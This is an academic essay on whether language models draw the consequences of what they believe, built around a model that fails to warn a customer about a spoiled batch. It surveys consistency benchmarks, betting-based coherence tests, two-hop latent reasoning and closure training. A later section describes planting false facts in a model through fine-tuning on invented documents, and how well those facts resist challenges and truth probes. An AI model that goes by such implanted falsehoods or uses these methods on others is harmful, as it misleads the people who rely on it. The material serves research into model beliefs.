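Clarke denies that the author in the preface paradox has inconsistent beliefs. He imagines Jennifer, a historian, lecturing on her book. Professor Socrates accuses her of arrogance, because she has made many claims and must therefore think she has made no mistakes. The accusation is absurd, and Clarke thinks Jennifer can reasonably reply that she never claimed to be free of error. Admitting that her beliefs are inconsistent would be a much less satisfying reply.

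Clarke explains this by saying that what a person believes depends on which possibilities she takes seriously. Jennifer considers different ways that history could have gone when she writes the body of the book, but in the preface she considers her own fallibility and believes only that each claim is very likely. Clarke holds that beliefs need to be consistent only within a context, because people consider the premises and conclusion of an argument together.

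He also gives a case with only two claims. One expert tells Jennifer that team A will not win a basketball game, and another tells her that team B will not win. She also has excellent evidence that the game will not end in a draw. She shouldn't believe all three things. Instead, she should believe of each team only that, according to her evidence, it will not win.

For batch 14, this helps only if the customer's question made sensor faults or mistakes in the rules a serious possibility. "Are you sure your records are right?" might do that, but "Is anything wrong with batch 14?" probably would not. Clarke says that, within one context, a person believes whatever is true in all the possibilities she finds most plausible. This restores full closure within that context, which brings back Hintikka's problem of logical omniscience.

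### Telling a missed inference from a loss of confidence

Suppose the model says separately of each of the twenty batches in a shipment that it is safe to sell, with a credence of 0.95. A customer asks whether the whole shipment is safe, and the model says that it can't confirm this. If the doubts are independent, the model is right to be cautious, because the probability that all twenty batches are safe is only about 0.36. A scorer who assumes closure across several premises will still say that the model has contradicted itself.

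The same excuse does not work for batch 14. If the model has a credence of 0.95 in each premise, its credence that staff must discard the batch cannot coherently be below 0.90. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, the model may not believe the conclusion, but it should still tell the customer that staff probably have to discard the batch. A doubt of at most ten per cent does not justify the model's saying that it knows of no reason to discard it.

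To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator needs the model's credence in each premise, in the conjunction of the premises and in the conclusion. "Yes" and "no" answers are not enough, because a model could say "yes" both at 0.75 and at 0.99. The table gives four possible results for batch 14:

| Temperature | Rule | Both | Must discard | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | No missed inference |
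| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Appropriate loss of confidence |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | The model did not combine the premises |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.30 | The model combined the premises but missed what follows |

The evaluator should also ask the model how likely one premise is, assuming another is true, to find out how it relates them. In the shipment example, a credence of 0.95 that all twenty batches are safe would be reasonable if the model treated the batches as either all safe or all unsafe, but overconfident if it treated their risks as independent.

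If a model holds twenty premises at 0.95 each, the lower bound on its credence in the conclusion is zero, so an evaluator can't use that bound to detect a missed inference. The evaluator can instead add the premises one at a time, since each new premise should lower the model's credence in the conjunction by at most 0.05. If that credence falls from 0.80 to 0.50 when the model considers one more premise, the model has made a mistake, even though 0.50 is well above the overall bound.

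The evaluator should ask all these questions in copies of the customer's conversation, not the employees'. The question about the conclusion should go in a separate copy, because asking about the conjunction puts the two premises next to each other.

A model's stated probabilities will vary from run to run and often break the laws of probability even in simple cases, so the evaluator should average many answers and ignore small violations. If the credence in each premise could be off by 0.03, the lower limit for batch 14 could be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.96. A credence of 0.88 in the conclusion would then not establish a violation, but 0.30 would still be far too low.

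Coherence alone does not show that a loss of confidence is appropriate. If a model gives a credence of only 0.60 to a temperature clearly recorded in a reliable log, its doubts about batch 14 may be coherent, but they are excessive. To detect this, the evaluator has to check, across many batches, whether about 60 per cent of the statements to which the model gives 0.60 are true.

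## Whether models' answers respect simple logic

Few benchmarks collect all the credences needed to tell a missed inference from a justified doubt. Most record only whether a model says "yes" or "no", and the word "consistency" covers three different things that they measure:

- *Non-contradiction*: the model never affirms both a statement and its negation.
- *Stability under rewording*: the model gives the same answer to questions that mean the same thing.
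- *Acceptance of consequences*: a model that affirms some premises also affirms what follows from them.

Only checking whether a model accepts the consequences of its beliefs tests the kind of closure at issue with batch 14. Stability under rewording is the simplest case of the one-premise rule, since two wordings of one claim entail each other, but a model can be stable in this way without ever combining two beliefs.

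A model can have one of these properties and lack another. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) mentions that Llama 2 70B answered "yes" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?". A model that said "yes" to everything would contradict itself, but it would also accept every consequence of its answers. The reply about batch 14 contradicts neither premise but leaves out what follows from them.

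### Asking about the premises, then the conclusion

The study closest to the batch 14 example uses Leap-of-Thought, a dataset from 2020. A typical item combines a general claim, "A bird has a wing", with a particular one, "A blackbird is a bird", which together imply that a blackbird has a wing. The storage rule and the temperature imply in much the same way that batch 14 must be discarded.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, used the dataset to test RoBERTa-base, a very small model by today's standards, which they had fine-tuned to label statements true or false. When the model was right about a premise, such as "A viper is a vertebrate", it was right about the consequence, "A viper has a brain", 85.6 per cent of the time. They did not ask the model whether vertebrates have brains. When the model denied a consequence, such as that a viper has a brain,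 it should also have denied the premise that a viper is a vertebrate, but it did so only 16.5 per cent of the time.

Neither figure shows that one answer depends on the other, because the model might have learned most of the facts separately. An editing experiment by Hase and colleagues is better evidence. They took premises that the model had wrongly labelled false, adjusted its weights until it labelled them true, and asked about the consequences again. Accuracy on the consequences rose from 58.3 to 75.5 per cent, while about 95 per cent of the model's other answers stayed the same. So changing the answer on a premise had some effect on the answers about its consequences. But when they mapped which answers changed together, most of the connections looked random.

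Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, asked models about both premises as well as the conclusion. They removed 593 flawed items, which left 696. They then gave each of 14 models one statement at a time and allowed only 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". A model's score is the percentage of cases in which it affirmed the conclusion, among those where it affirmed both premises. Scores ranged from 72.6 per cent for Claude 2.0 to 88.6 per cent for Claude Instant 1.2. GPT-4 scored 84.7 per cent and Claude 3 Opus 84.0.

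GPT-4 denied about 15 per cent of the conclusions whose premises it had affirmed. It could not answer "I don't know", so in these cases it contradicted itself as well as missing a consequence. This fits Cherniak's account of minimal rationality, which allows for occasional misses.

High scores are weaker evidence for closure than they seem, because a model can affirm a common fact, such as that blackbirds have wings, without deriving it from anything. The score also rose with accuracy across the 14 models (correlation 0.83). Experiments in which a model learns invented facts separately during training are better at ruling out the possibility that it affirms a conclusion without deriving it.

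Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers, because general claims like "birds fly" allow exceptions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the familiar example of ostriches, which are birds and do not fly. A model can therefore be right to affirm that birds fly and that ostriches are birds, yet deny that ostriches fly. The storage rule covers *any* batch above 8 °C, so batch 14 cannot be an exception.

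Nobody seems to have rerun this test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the figures describe systems that developers have long since replaced. The nearest recent result is in *PotARCin* (2026), which had models write the rule behind a visual puzzle as a program, then compared that program with the models' answers to other tasks on the same puzzle. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, GPT-5.4's answers matched its own rule 93.6 per cent of the time when it had to classify examples, but 77.0 and 83.2 per cent of the time in two tasks where it had to produce an exact grid. Some of these mismatches are not evidence about closure, because the rule the model wrote was wrong.

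### When the question contains the premises

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five correctly.

| Model | Base questions correct | Families consistent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
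| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The scoring partly explains the low figure for GPT-5.4-mini. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each question right would get all five right in only 59 per cent of families. But GPT-5.4-mini's errors were concentrated in certain reformulations. It was right on 98.7 per cent of sentences put into the passive, 84.6 per cent of double negations and 72.4 per cent of contrapositives, which turn "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

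With more reasoning, GPT-5.4's consistency rose from 50 to 94 per cent on nested negations but fell from 92 to 20 per cent on questions about "all" and "some". All 119 of its "Cannot be determined" answers to those questions were wrong.

These results are much more about reasoning from a given text than about stored belief. A typical item states that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The model can answer from the text alone, without believing that it is raining anywhere. Other items do rely on a stored fact, such as that cats are mammals, but express it with up to three negations. A model that gets one of these wrong has probably lost track of the negations, and may still believe that cats are mammals.

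The results do help us choose between fragmentation and Schwarz's account, which make different predictions when all the premises are in one question. GPT-5.4 answered every version correctly in all 50 families of multi-step inference. If a model like this fails to warn the customer about batch 14, the more likely explanation is that it never brought the two facts together, which fits fragmentation. GPT-5.4-mini's trouble with contrapositives fits Schwarz's account better, because the question contained all the facts and only their format was awkward.

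A model can also appear to follow logic because it favours one answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models inferences containing words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if Savir goes to the party then Ashwin will, and Savir will probably go, so Ashwin will probably go. They scored each model by its accuracy on "yes" cases or on "no" cases, whichever was lower. Only nine models beat chance, and most leaned towards one answer whatever the inference.

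A model that tends to answer "yes" would do very well on Leap-of-Thought, because the score counts only affirmed conclusions. A fair test of closure therefore has to include conclusions that do *not* follow. Hasan and colleagues include one such step, Kyburg's "conjunctivitis", which goes from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably both".

### Facts with many connections and facts with few

Some researchers test sets of related facts instead of single inferences. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, which suggested high confidence. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent.

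They then scored each fact by how well the model knew the facts around it. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts in which the model answers correctly, the score for a fact with $m$ neighbours is

$$S = \hat p(\text{fact}) \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p(\text{neighbour}_i)\right)^{1/m}$$

Suppose a fact has four neighbours, and the model always gets the fact and three of the neighbours right but gets the fourth right one time in ten. The score is then $0.1^{1/4}$, or about 0.56. In the study, each fact had about eight neighbours, including facts one must know first, logical implications and loosely associated facts.

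Pressure from other agents lowered accuracy less for facts with high scores. Among facts that Qwen3 always got right in neutral conditions, accuracy fell by 17.6 per cent for the best-connected 35 per cent and by 28.8 per cent for the worst-connected 35 per cent. For the version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, the drops were 11.3 and 22.6 per cent.

This gives some support to Davidson's view that isolated beliefs are not really beliefs, or at least to the weaker view that they are more fragile. It provides less evidence about closure, because the score mixes implications with associations. The score also rewards true answers instead of consistent ones, so a model that believed a falsehood and everything that followed from it would score badly.

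### Bets that a model is sure to lose

Bets can show whether someone has missed an inference or has a justified doubt, which "yes" and "no" answers can't. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together are certain to lose someone money, even though they consider the odds of each bet fair. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book exactly when it breaks the laws of probability.

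Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a statement is true, and the model treats its credence as a fair price. It has a credence of 0.95 in each premise about batch 14 and 0.30 in the conclusion. A trader sells the model a ticket on each premise for 95p and buys one from it on the conclusion for 30p, which leaves the trader £1.60 ahead. If both premises are true, so is the conclusion, and the trader pays out £2 and gets £1 back. Otherwise, the trader pays out at most £1. The trader therefore keeps at least 60p either way, or 20p for each ticket.

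The model's credence in the conclusion is 0.30, but its credences in the premises require at least 0.90, and that 60p is the difference. If the model's credence in the conclusion were 0.90 or a little higher, the trader could not make a sure profit from these tickets. Bets therefore penalise a missed inference but not reasonable doubt.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models in this way, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model 60 days of returns for a stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events the next day. In one especially bad case, the answers were 0.40 that the return would fall in one range, 0.38 that it would fall in the next, and 0.82 that it would fall in one or the other.

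The average profit a trader could guarantee ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' forecasts differed much less in accuracy. Incoherence grew when the questions linked two stocks or several days. GPT-OSS-120B also became much less coherent when the user made the irrelevant remark that they were feeling optimistic about the stock.

The most useful result for the batch 14 case is that GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one query instead of in separate sessions. Random variation can't explain the difference, since 95 per cent of its answers to the separate questions were the same in all five rounds. Elga and Rayo's access tables allow this pattern because they require coherence only among the statements an agent is attending to.

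Other work found similar problems. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports that seven frontier models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they obeyed the law of total probability. Under this law, an event's probability is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a probabilistic version of the one-premise rule, which a model breaks if it considers an event more likely than a broader event that contains it.

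Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, comes closer to the form of the batch 14 inference, with bets on "p", "if p then q" and "q". A bettor's median guaranteed profit against four small models was between 0.345 and 0.500 per unit staked. Most of this must come from something other than a failure to accept consequences, because a model that was certain of both premises and certain that the conclusion was false would lose only a third of the total stake. Profits above a third arise when a model rejects "if p then q" while affirming q or denying p. In standard logic, the conditional is true in those cases, but ordinary speakers often don't count it as true, as Dragonevskiy acknowledges.

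The results on context are easier to interpret. Dragonevskiy asked about the same statements in two formats, a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one. For 13 per cent of the statements, a trader could exploit the difference between a 7-billion-parameter model's two answers to make more than 0.25 per unit staked.

Dragonevskiy also proves that training on text can cause this. Suppose half the writers in a training corpus affirm a claim, half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A perfect text predictor will then be more confident of the claim when a question is in the style of those who affirm it. More text of the same kind doesn't remove this difference in confidence, because the difference helps the model predict what comes next. A model might likewise have different credences about batch 14 when answering an employee's query than when answering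 a customer's message.

### Imposing closure

Researchers can make a model's inconsistent answers fit together without retraining the model, as they did in 2021 with a system called BeliefBank. According to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, the system stores the model's answers in a memory and compares them with a list of implications that people supplied. A *MaxSAT solver*, a program that satisfies as much of a weighted list of constraints as it can, then flips answers that clash with the others. The system also includes relevant stored answers in the prompt when it asks the model further questions.

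Suppose the memory contains "yes" to the temperature and "yes" to the rule, each with a weight of 9, and "no" to discarding batch 14, with a weight of 3. Changing the "no" to "yes" satisfies the implication while overriding the least weight. But if the temperature had a weight of only 2, perhaps because the log was unreliable, the solver would change that answer to "no" instead, as Harman would allow.

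Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, change the model itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a starting statement, either from a trusted source or from the model.
2. Prompt the model to write other statements that the starting statement implies or contradicts.
3. Get the model's probability that each statement is true, including the starting one.
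4. Consider every way of labelling the statements true or false, rule out those that break an implication or accept a contradiction, and choose the most probable of the rest.
5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

For example, suppose the model gives 0.9 to the statement that the warehouse stored batch 14 at 12 °C, and writes "Staff must discard batch 14" as an implication, but gives it only 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities gives each labelling a score:

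| Temperature | Must discard | Score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | Yes |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | No, breaks the implication |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | Yes |

The best allowed labelling makes both statements true, so the method trains the model on both. If the model had given the conclusion a probability of only 0.05, labelling both false would have scored higher (0.095 against 0.045), and the model would have lost its belief about the temperature. When the starting statement comes from a trusted source, the method avoids this by fixing that statement as true.

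Akyürek and colleagues define closure with one premise at a time, so in this example the model has to supply the storage rule itself in the second step. If it does not use the rule when listing what the temperature implies, the method never finds the conclusion.

They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with a set of factual claims. Without any outside data, it raised the model's accuracy at judging the claims from 71.7 to 83.5 per cent. But training on the starting statements alone gave 80.0 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Leaving out the consistency check in the fourth step lowered accuracy to 77.5 per cent, so choosing a consistent set of statements seemed to matter. These figures measure only accuracy, and a model can become more accurate without accepting more consequences of what it believes.

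A model can also become more coherent without becoming more accurate. Dragonevskiy trained a small model against a trader that looked for guaranteed profits. In some early runs, the model became coherent by giving every statement a credence of 0.5, or by giving extremely confident credences with little relation to the truth. Also rewarding the model for accuracy on known facts made training much more reliable.

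### Whether the model believed the consequences before the repair

Suppose researchers use deductive closure training on the model that answered the customer, and it now warns people about batch 14. One could argue that the model believed the conclusion all along and that training only made it more willing to say so. When the starting statements come from the model, the method adds no outside information, and the model itself works out what follows from them.

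But the same could be said of a student who works out the consequences of some axioms without a textbook. Bjerring and Skipper's distinction fits both cases better. Before the repair, the model could reach the conclusion by reasoning through some steps. The researchers prompted it to take those steps and then changed its weights so that it had the conclusion ready. The same method can also lead a model to reject the premise it started from, so it would be odd to say that the model had believed the conclusion all along.

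The repair may not make the model's beliefs closed under entailment in general. Training on "Staff must discard batch 14" can add that statement to the model's explicit beliefs about the temperature and the rule without making the model any better at combining the two. If an engineer then corrected the log from 12 °C to 5 °C, the model might accept the new temperature but still tell customers that staff must discard the batch.

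To find out what the model believed before the repair, researchers would need to ask an unrepaired copy whether to discard batch 14, with neither premise in the prompt, and have it answer "yes" or "no" immediately.

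## Facts a model can state but not combine

Researchers have run many tests of this kind, mostly with simpler facts than a storage rule. Suppose a model can state that Ida Berg manages the northern depot and that she was born in Oslo, and someone asks it where the manager of the northern depot was born. This is a *two-hop question*. The first hop goes from the depot to its manager, and the second goes from the manager to her birthplace. Ida Berg, whom the question never names, is the *bridge* between them. To answer immediately, the model needs *latent reasoning*, which is inference it carries out in its activations without writing out the steps.

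The batch 14 inference has roughly this two-hop structure, with the temperature as the bridge. But the customer asked only whether anything was wrong, whereas a two-hop question asks for the conclusion directly. A model that fails a two-hop question has therefore missed the conclusion even when asked for it.

### Perfect recall and chance-level answers

Correct answers about real people are weak evidence that a model can combine facts. A model that can name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have read a sentence that mentions both John Lennon's song and Yoko Ono. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled this out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing 693 chains of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing.

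They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts in a chain were always in separate documents. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn what kind of question to expect. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions about the other 243 chains.

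All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the two-hop questions when they could first write down who Russ was married to. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues also checked the probabilities that Llama and Qwen assigned to the answers. Both models gave the correct cities about the same probability as cities shuffled at random among the questions. Learning both premises had therefore not made the true conclusion noticeably more probable than a false one.

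One possible cause is the order in which a model stores facts. Its layers run in a fixed sequence, so if it looks up Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's spouse in a later one, it identifies the bridge, Hay, too late to use the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. This did not help, and neither did extra training that rewarded the model for representing the bridge in a middle layer as it read the question.

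### When silent combination works

The same study found three conditions in which a model could combine facts without writing out its reasoning. In one, both facts appeared in the same training document, and Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions correctly. The model may have stored those answers as further facts rather than inferring them, because training can link Russ and Showing directly if they appear in one document.

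The model also sometimes combined the two facts silently when both were in the prompt, mixed in with facts about ten other chains, so that it did not have to recall anything from its weights.

In the third condition, one fact was invented and the other was real. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and it could already name Scala's creator. Over 17 sets of facts, it stated the invented ones correctly more than 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent of the time. It answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, roughly a third of the rate expected if it had combined the facts whenever it could state both. No training document could have connected the fictional woman to Scala's creator, so this is very good evidence of latent reasoning.

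Balesni and colleagues could not explain why a real fact made such a difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest a reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). They trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented symbolic facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, whether or not the first fact had. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training went on.

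The lower layers formed the bridge correctly in both cases, and the problem was in the upper layers. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers learn only to turn that answer into output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to do a second lookup, which they had never learned to do for facts that appeared only on their own.

This would explain the results with invented and real facts. In the invented chains that Balesni and colleagues used for testing, the training had never used Hay's birthplace to answer a question about anyone else. But the web probably contains many sentences that refer indirectly to the creator of Scala.

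If large models work the same way, a model's ability to apply the storage rule without writing it down depends on how its training text used the rule. Text that describes staff applying the rule to other batches might teach the model to apply it to batch 14. If the text only states the rule, the model could recite it perfectly and still need to write it down before using it.

Models can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with between 1.3 billion and 8 billion weights, and tested them on short prompts about birth years. When the prompt stated the year directly, the models found it at least 99.1 per cent of the time. In the two-hop version, the prompt gave birth years for three people and linked three more to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". When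 asked about one of the linked people, nearly all the models scored close to 33.3 per cent, the score for guessing among the three years.

Only the largest Transformers, the standard type of model, did better, at about 50 per cent, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage. None of these models had been fine-tuned as an assistant, and they were trained on much less text than commercial models. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that combined facts in a prompt in the study by Balesni and colleagues, was trained on about 15 times as much text.

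### What the best models can do silently

Larger and newer models do much better, though their success depends on the kind of fact involved. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models they tested combined the facts without writing out the steps in 80 per cent of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5 per cent when it was a year.

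That would be a problem for batch 14, where the bridge is a number. But more recent models can handle numerical bridges, as Greenblatt found in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 60 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 34 per cent with three hops, and every model was at or near chance with four. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, though there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

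Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 got these scores when a count from 1 to 300 followed the question. The count gives the model more tokens to compute over, though it contains no information about Tesla. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17 per cent.

By September 2026, models could go further still. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, made up 24 questions and told two OpenAI models to answer on the very first token. Several of the questions are versions of one another. The model has to find the inventor after whom a capital city's airport is named, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The versions below differ in how they identify the capital:

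| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

From an informal test with 20 or 50 attempts per question, Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and that Sol can manage two or three. Astra's accuracy falls gradually as the chain gets longer, so wherever the limited-depth rule puts its cutoff, it might treat two conclusions differently even though the model reaches them almost equally reliably.

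The kind of task matters as well as the number of steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup test of up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 answered 63 per cent. But without written reasoning, Astra solved only 31 per cent of sudoku puzzles and 15 per cent of KenKen puzzles.

The study also estimates how long a task takes people when Astra can complete it half the time without writing anything. The estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The method comes from Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tested 14 earlier models. The estimate is very rough because Astra did so well on the existing tests that the researchers had to add ten hypothetical harder ones and assume it would score zero on them. Astra also fails some multi-hop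 questions that Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so the time people take is a poor guide to which conclusions the model can reach without writing anything.

Astra's design may partly explain its improvement. Zhang and colleagues fixed their small model by *looping* it, feeding its internal states back through the same layers for a second pass. The layers that had learned to look up facts could then do the second lookup too. Raschka discusses rumours that Astra has a looped design in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*. Subramani finds looping a plausible reason for Astra's improvement, though he reports that OpenAI attributes it to greater intelligence instead.

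If someone asked directly whether to discard the batch, a model as capable as Astra could very probably combine a temperature with a storage rule without writing out the steps. If it failed to warn the customer, the number of steps probably wouldn't be the reason.

### The reversal curse

An earlier and more famous failure involved only one fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on a fact in one order often could not produce it in the other. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" might be unable to complete "The first woman in space was". The step from one sentence to the other hardly seems like an inference, and even the one-premise closure rule covers it.

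Berglund et al. (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training text put the description before the name, GPT-3 supplied the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the training text put the name first and the prompt gave the description, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Adding paraphrases to the training text and using larger models did not help.

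The researchers found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. Given the name of a parent it had correctly identified, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

The likely cause is that models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so a sentence that starts with a name and ends with a description teaches them to get from the name to the description but not the reverse. Models have less trouble with well-known facts because people write them in both orders. The problem also disappears when the fact is in the prompt, where GPT-4 could reverse it easily.

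The models tested in 2023 are obsolete, so the percentages don't show how often a current model fails in this way. But the finding still affects how researchers design experiments. When Balesni and colleagues put two facts in the same document, they kept them in logical order to avoid the reversal curse. They also cite evidence that it arises in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

The reversal curse may not involve a missing belief. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model learns to predict what people would write, so it might have inferred the reversed fact without producing it. The flat probabilities make this less likely. But on Hintikka's approach, "Tereshkova was the first woman in space" and its reversal express a single belief, because they are true in exactly the same worlds. A model with the curse could have that belief but be able to retrieve it only from the name. Similarly,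 Elga and Rayo's crossword solver can confirm that "dreamt" is a word but cannot think of it when he sees the blanks.

This explanation is much less plausible for two-hop questions. "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" are different facts, and no one could work out from either one alone where Russ's spouse was born.

### Implanted facts

Because Slocum and colleagues judge the depth of a belief partly by its consequences, a model that could not combine facts silently would do badly on their tests if it had to answer without writing. The cake-baking experiment was one of 24 in which the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a false fact. They tried three ways of doing this:

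- *Prompting*: a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation presents the falsehood as true.
- *Direct editing*: an algorithm changes selected weights so that the model associates a subject with a new answer.
- *Training on documents*: the researchers fine-tune the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other texts in which the fact is true, together with the same number of ordinary web pages.

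The false facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were about recent events, such as the claim that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most absurd contradicted basic science or history.

Slocum and colleagues tested each fact's consequences by giving the model practical tasks, asking about direct effects of the fact without mentioning it, and asking for rough estimates of quantities the fact would change. Prompting and training on documents both did well, except on practical tasks involving the most absurd facts. Direct editing did badly, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. On the strict reading, the model's beliefs in the batch 14 case may be similar.

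The researchers then challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four rounds. The model often abandoned false facts it had been given in a prompt, but it mostly kept those it had learned from documents, except for some of the most absurd ones. It sometimes even tried to persuade the other model that a fact learned from documents was true. When Qwen3-32B learned six false facts from documents, up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning did not consistently weaken them either.

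The probe results were more mixed. An ordinary truth probe generally marked false facts as true, whether they came from prompting or documents, and marked the facts they replaced as false. The most absurd facts were again the exception. For a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell truths from implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed the invented events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before. The researchers note that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, since the invented documents may have left some other mark, such as a tendency to use words expressing surprise.

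The prompting results suggest that a model can reason from a claim to its consequences without believing the claim. The prompted model used the false fact in code and in estimates, then gave it up when challenged. People also reason from claims they don't believe, as when someone supposes for the sake of argument that cakes bake at 450 °F and works out what would follow. Even if the model warned every customer about batches stored above 8 °C, it might be applying the rule only because the company's prompt told it to.

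The results for documents are also limited evidence for closure. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its possible implications. The model may therefore have learned some consequences from the documents instead of inferring them. It could also write out its rough estimates step by step. These tests show that a model can integrate an implanted fact with its other beliefs, but they don't show that it had drawn a particular consequence before it was given the task.

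### Whether written reasoning reveals a belief or creates it

The models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment learned that Russ's spouse is Hay and learned where Hay was born, but they could say where Russ's spouse was born only if they wrote out the steps first. One view is that they already believed the answer and writing revealed it, and the other is that they came to believe it by writing.

The best argument that writing reveals a belief starts from the fact that nothing outside the model supplied the answer. The weights were the same before and after, and the question contained no clue about Showing. We also credit people with beliefs they have never put into words. An adult who has never considered whether Napoleon owned a dishwasher will say at once that he didn't, and it would be odd to insist that she had no view until someone asked. Attributing the belief in advance is also useful.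 If a company always has its model reason in writing before acting, someone who assumes the model already believes the answer will usually predict its actions correctly.

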